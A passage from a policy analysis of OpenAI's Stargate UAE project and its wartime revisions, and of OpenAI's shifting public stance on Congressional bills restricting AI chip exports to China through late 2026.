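Construction of the 1-gigawatt cluster, estimated to cost $30 billion, began in 2025. In June 2026, the first phase was due to open before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the expected date for the first 200 megawatts.

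By then a war had changed the plans for the rest of the campus. Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours after American and Israeli airstrikes. In March 2026 it damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

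According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), Emirati officials now expect to spread the remaining data centres across the country and may put some underground. The first phase is to go ahead with added protection against air attack. Reuters attributed these details to six unnamed people and could not establish how close the new plan was to completion. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress".

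OpenAI's business with the Emirati government has since grown. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements signed in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026, with Altman present. Under one of them, OpenAI's models help officials check permit applications against government rules, starting with food imports, and officials make the final decisions. Another is a five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) mentions reports that funds in the region were discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

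### The deal against OpenAI's March 2025 tests

OpenAI's March plan asked countries that were not American allies to commit to democratic AI principles. OpenAI describes its programme for countries as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships", but its announcement of Stargate UAE contains no such commitment from the Emirati government. The Emirates do reasonably well on one of the three principles, users' freedom to direct AI tools, because ChatGPT will be widely available there. They do badly on the principle that governments should not use AI to control their citizens, given their record of surveillance. The government may have made a commitment privately, but on the public evidence the Emirates do not meet the March plan's condition.

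Diversion is harder to judge, because the public documents on Stargate UAE do not establish whether the Emirates have a "history of failing" to stop controlled chips from leaving, which was OpenAI's criterion for Tier II. G42 had already given up its Chinese investments and Huawei equipment under the Biden administration, and Reuters reports that the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China as part of the 2025 deal. These concessions directly address Washington's worry about China, but past business with Chinese companies is not the same as a record of letting controlled chips leave the country.

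Smuggling racks of chips out of a huge data centre with several American partners would also be difficult. A more likely danger is that a Chinese company rents the data centre's computing power. The November 2026 rule covers this case by requiring a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop buyers from getting around the controls on physical shipments. OpenAI's five security terms from March 2025 did not clearly cover ordinary Chinese commercial customers.

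The deal's record on those terms is mixed:

| OpenAI's suggested term | Public evidence on Stargate UAE | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No relationships with the military or intelligence services of Tier III countries | The Emirates promised to cut AI ties with China, but the detailed terms are not public | Cannot be judged |
| No military or intelligence work for those countries or "human rights violators" | Emirati planners expect the wider campus to hold military data | Fails if the Emirates count as a violator |
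| No Chinese-made equipment or unsafe Chinese models | G42 removed its Huawei equipment, and the named technology suppliers are American | Probably met for equipment, unknown for models |
| Corporate control by companies based in Tier I | G42 leads the project, with American companies as partners | Depends on the Emirates' own tier |
| Cybersecurity, staff security and protection of model weights | OpenAI's announcement gives no specific measures | Cannot be judged |

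Whether the project met the term on corporate control depends on how OpenAI would have classified the Emirates. If the country belonged in Tier I, G42 would qualify as a company based there. In Tier II, a project controlled by an Emirati company would break the term, unless control meant day-to-day operation. The partners said at launch that G42 would build the data centre and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. G42 also has close ties to the state, since Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls it, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

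Protecting model weights is already a practical matter, because at least some of OpenAI's weights are presumably in the Emirates now. The permit-checking system runs on chips there through what Stanciuc calls OpenAI's "local inference service", and a model can only run where its weights are. None of OpenAI's March terms dealt with missile attack, the danger that has since changed the campus plans most.

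### Can the Emirates be a partner in democratic AI?

Critics of the deal argue that an unelected government with a record of surveillance and repression cannot be a partner in democratic AI. Hereditary rulers govern the seven emirates, and political parties are illegal. In 2018 a court sentenced the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison over his social media posts. The following year The New York Times reported that American officials believed the Emirati government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app that reporters linked to G42, to spy on its users. ToTok's founders denied it. A capable language model would be very useful to a government that wanted to read its citizens' messages, because it could read far more of them than human analysts could.

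OpenAI does not directly address this objection in its launch announcement. It describes the project as "helping allies gain access to transformative AI responsibly and securely" and as a step towards a "democratically powered AI network". In his Senate statement, Altman wanted an American-led AI "built on democratic values like freedom and transparency" to prevail over an authoritarian one. In Abu Dhabi in November 2026, he praised the Emirates for setting "a bold, global standard for AI integration".

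In these statements "democratic" describes the supplier. American companies design the models and the chips, so the network counts as democratic whoever the customer is. That defence of the Emirati deal has some force if the alternative is a Chinese supplier with fewer scruples. But Lehane applied the word to customers in his op-ed that May, when he wrote that authoritarian regimes would be excluded. That would exclude the Emirates, which are authoritarian in any ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI's March plan had left both meanings open, and the Emirati deal relies on "democratic" describing the supplier.

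A better defence is that a deal gives the United States some influence over what the buyer does. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that such agreements can carry conditions. The Carnegie Endowment wanted Washington to "drive a hard bargain" with the Gulf states and make them stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors. The administration seems to have obtained something close to that. Chips also wear out and become outdated, so a buyer who wants to stay current needs new licences to replace them.

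The known conditions, however, concern China, security and investment in America, not what the Emirati government may do to its own citizens with the computing power. Washington or OpenAI could have asked for a condition on that. OpenAI is in a better position than a chip maker to enforce one, because it can refuse a use of its models or withdraw the service, while Nvidia cannot easily control how a customer uses a chip after delivery. It is less certain that OpenAI would act against a government that is also a large customer and an investor in Stargate. The American government also has reasons to avoid the subject, since it wants Emirati money for American data centres and keeps troops at Al Dhafra.

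## OpenAI's changing stance on chip sales to China

OpenAI wanted American chips to reach most of the world, but not China. In its March 2025 submission, it supported keeping China under "strict export controls" and suggested that they might cover more kinds of chip. It added little on the subject in its later papers, even while Congress worked on tougher limits than the administration wanted. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI supported the congressional effort.

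### From "strict export controls" to a single line

Altman was the first to sound doubtful about chip controls. In August 2025 he told reporters that they might not be enough, because China could build its own chip factories or find other ways around them. This was a remark in conversation, not company policy, and he may still have wanted to keep the controls even if he thought them insufficient. But OpenAI had suggested extending them only five months earlier.

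On 27 October 2025 Lehane sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy an 11-page letter that discusses China mainly as a rival in electricity. According to the letter, China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51. OpenAI calls the difference the "electron gap" and asks for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. The letter does not mention chip sales to China.

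OpenAI did ask BIS to relax some export rules for AI safety testing. It wanted BIS and the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the State Department office that licenses arms exports, to issue "general authorizations" for exports and "deemed exports" related to this work, or to confirm that companies did not need them. A deemed export occurs when someone shares controlled technical information with a foreign citizen inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country.

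To test whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, OpenAI needs a chemist to write down what a correct answer would contain, and some of that may be controlled information. If a colleague who is an Indian citizen then compares the model's answers with the chemist's notes, OpenAI may need a licence, even if both work in San Francisco. A general authorisation would let vetted staff do such tests without a long wait for approval. The request covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work and "other sensitive domains".

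*OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) includes this request in its account of how OpenAI's public line softened. The request is poor evidence of softening, because granting it would not send any chips to China, and a company could want both faster safety testing and strict chip controls. The letter's omission of chip sales is slightly stronger evidence, since OpenAI had raised the subject with the same White House office in March, but a letter mostly about power stations is not an obvious place to discuss it.

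In May 2026, hours before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in China, Lehane said OpenAI would support a global governance body for AI, led by the United States and with China as a member. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI in some ways "transcends" traditional trade issues. The proposal was friendlier to China than the March 2025 plan, which defined the market for American AI as the whole world except China and its few allies. But it did not commit OpenAI to anything on chips. A country can support joint governance with a rival and still restrict sales to it, as Washington did when it negotiated arms control with Moscow for decades while refusing to sell it advanced computers.

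The following month OpenAI proposed a federal framework for AI. According to Stan, its only line on the subject was a call to "strengthen export controls", which did not name China. Without a country or a product, the line commits OpenAI to very little. A senator who wanted to ban chip sales to China could agree with it, and so could a chip maker who only wanted the government to catch more smugglers. OpenAI could have named one of the specific bills already before Congress.

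### The three chip bills

The bills followed the GAIN AI Act, a failed 2025 proposal that would have made chip makers serve American customers before exporting to China and other "countries of concern". The Senate passed it, but negotiators dropped it from the final version of the annual defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Lawfare. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, had led the effort against it. OpenAI stood to gain from the act as a large American buyer of chips, while Nvidia stood to lose sales.

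In December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20 that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in response that month. The bill would give his committee and the Senate Banking Committee 30 days to review a licence for advanced chips and potentially block it, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Congress already has a similar power over arms sales. The bill covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, according to crypto.news.

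Mast scheduled a committee vote for 21 January 2026 despite objections from Sacks. Tom's Hardware reported that the committee advanced the bill. All but two members voted for it, according to crypto.news, which dates the vote to April.

The version that senators later negotiated goes further than a review and would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get its 30-day review window for other advanced chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the bill also covers Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.

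The second bill, the Chip Security Act, deals with diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the text passed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 permits about four "chip security mechanisms", including location checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site. News reports often describe the bill as a requirement to track the location of exported chips, which is stricter than the text. The Commerce Department would choose among the mechanisms, and would have up to a year after the bill became law to start requiring one.

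Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. A buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips back into the building or move incriminating equipment out. This is a good objection to using audits alone, but it applies much less to a chip that regularly reports its location.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. China could get around a ban on buying advanced chips by making its own, as Altman had suggested in August 2025, but it would need equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Negotiators softened the part on servicing. According to Faisal, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned it from doing so. ASML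 expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year.

OpenAI had floated something close to each bill in its March 2025 submission:

| Bill | Main requirement | Nearest idea in OpenAI's March 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans Blackwell-class sales to countries of concern for at least 18 months and lets Congress block other licences | Extending controls to chips for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning |
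| Chip Security Act | Requires exported chips to have a mechanism that can reveal diversion | Hardware-enabled mechanisms for buyers in OpenAI's proposed Tier II |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Controlling components used to make AI chips |

The bills only partly resemble what OpenAI had suggested. OpenAI had written that its strategy "could" include these measures, and it had not suggested giving Congress a say over licences. Even so, it would be surprising if the company stayed out of the debate because it disagreed with the bills' general aims.

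Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, made the main case against limiting sales, arguing that licensed sales preserve American influence in China and that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market there, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). OpenAI used a similar argument for selling to other countries, that customers who cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones. It made an exception for China because it saw China as the competitor, and chips sold there would help China build better models.

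Beijing's behaviour has weakened Huang's argument. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Brookings reports that none had received any chips by mid-May 2026 because the Chinese government objected. If Beijing is willing to keep American chips out to help its own industry, Huawei may get its protected market whatever Congress does. This also suggests that a ban would change less in the short run than its supporters hope, at least for the H200. Beijing might be less willing to turn down the better Blackwell chips.

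### The defence bill

Supporters wanted all three measures in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A president who dislikes one part of the bill has to accept it or veto the whole bill. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that the Senate's version contained the measures by August 2026. The right-leaning groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action then urged House leaders to pass them too. The GAIN AI Act had also passed the Senate, but it failed when the two chambers negotiated a common text.

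On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including all three measures in the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, and Scott's was the last approval needed, according to Faisal. As of 4 December Congress had not released the final text or voted on it, so none of the three was law.

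### The report that OpenAI had gone quiet

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, Politico reported that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict limits on chip sales to China. It cited unnamed congressional aides and lobbyists with direct knowledge of the company's position. Supporters of the bills planned to press for them after the election and had been counting on OpenAI's help. In Stan's account, one aide says that OpenAI used to side with supporters of the limits but that its position has become "a bit more fuzzy". The aide added that this silence helps Nvidia.

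The aides were in a good position to notice if a company stopped contacting them. They also wanted OpenAI's support, and a story about its silence was a way to pressure it. The published record fits their account reasonably well, since OpenAI went from calling for "strict export controls" on China to including one general line. But the record does not show how hard the company had lobbied before. Stan writes that OpenAI openly called for strict limits for much of 2025, though by August of that year its chief executive was telling reporters that such limits might not work.

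Stan offers two explanations, one of which is money. OpenAI depends on Nvidia's chips, and in February 2026 Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in the company. In August Nvidia also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease, and to be the site's only chip supplier. Nvidia paid the $30 billion for shares, but it will pay under the guarantee only if the guarantee is called on. The guarantee may still be worth more to OpenAI, because it makes a very large project easier to finance. OpenAI therefore has good reason not to campaign against Nvidia's sales.

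The other explanation is politics. "They got the message," a lobbyist told Politico. "There is no appetite to challenge the president at this moment." Trump had approved the H200 sales, and he was close to Huang. OpenAI wanted a lot from his administration, including faster permits for power lines and approval for chip exports to the Emirates.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic buys Nvidia's chips, and the two compete for much of the same business. Anthropic backed several of the chip bills, and in September 2026 it left a major technology trade group because the group was trying to soften them. In early December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes. Nvidia had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic as well. Taking Nvidia's money therefore does not stop every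 company from supporting limits on chip sales, though OpenAI took more and also has the guarantee to consider.

### The November reversal

Less than a month after the Politico story, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI supported the effort in Congress. *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026), an article in the German web magazine Dr. Web, summarises the Bloomberg report as saying that OpenAI supports an initiative against China's access to AI chips. That support could be for all three bills, one of them or only their general purpose. The difference matters to OpenAI's business because the AI OVERWATCH Act would cover sales to China and a few other countries, while the Chip Security Act would also cover chips sent to data centres OpenAI uses in places like Abu Dhabi.

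During those weeks, Democrats won the midterm elections and prepared to take control of Congress in January, according to MLex's *Nvidia scandal sparks renewed push for AI chip export controls*. On 8 November Huang admitted to an affair. News reports identified the woman as an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, and said the US government believed she had spied for China. The spying claim remains an allegation.

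Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*. John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, supported an investigation into Huang's possible influence on chip policy. On the same day Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, described a growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Seyfferth's article appeared that evening, Washington time, so Bloomberg's report on OpenAI came out no later than the day Huang resigned.

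This timing fits the political explanation better than the financial one. Nvidia still owned its shares in OpenAI in November, and the Ohio guarantee was still in place. But supporting the bills had become less politically risky, now that Republican leaders were talking about limits too. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) suggested on 24 November that tighter controls might even pass with a veto-proof majority. The scandal also made it harder for Nvidia to object, however, so the financial explanation may account for part of the change.

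Nvidia's own position seems to have changed. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the AI OVERWATCH Act, said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill. "And now you're saying you're for it?" he asked Huang, Nvidia's chief executive (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026; Faisal). Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks had in mind.

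OpenAI's support carried some risk and was of some use, because it came three weeks before Scott gave the last approval the measures needed, and the White House had killed a similar bill at the same stage a year earlier. It would have helped the bills' supporters much more in October, when they were short of prominent allies in the industry.

### AI services for Chinese companies in Singapore

OpenAI has also confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore units of blacklisted Chinese firms. Chip controls do not cover these sales because the customer receives only a model's answers, which the rules do not treat as an export of the chips that produced them. The chips stay with the data centre's operator, and the weights stay under OpenAI's control. Nvidia would need a licence to ship H100s to the same Singapore office, since the 2023 rules apply to any company whose parent is in China.

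The sales are in tension with support for strict chip controls. The US government limits China's chips to limit what Chinese companies and the Chinese military can do with AI, and a company with access to OpenAI's models can do quite a lot with few chips of its own. A service is much easier to take back than a chip, because OpenAI can watch for misuse and close an account, but a customer can save the model's answers before the account closes and use them to train its own model.

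The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on data centres abroad comes closer to covering these sales but does not clearly cover them. It is aimed mainly at remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips and can train its own models on them, whereas OpenAI's customers can only use the models OpenAI offers. Heavy use of those models might still require a licence, depending on how BIS applies the rule's test of "significant" computing power.

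The AI OVERWATCH Act would put limits on remote access into a statute, making them harder to undo than a BIS rule. BIS can withdraw a rule without a vote in Congress, as it did with the diffusion rule.
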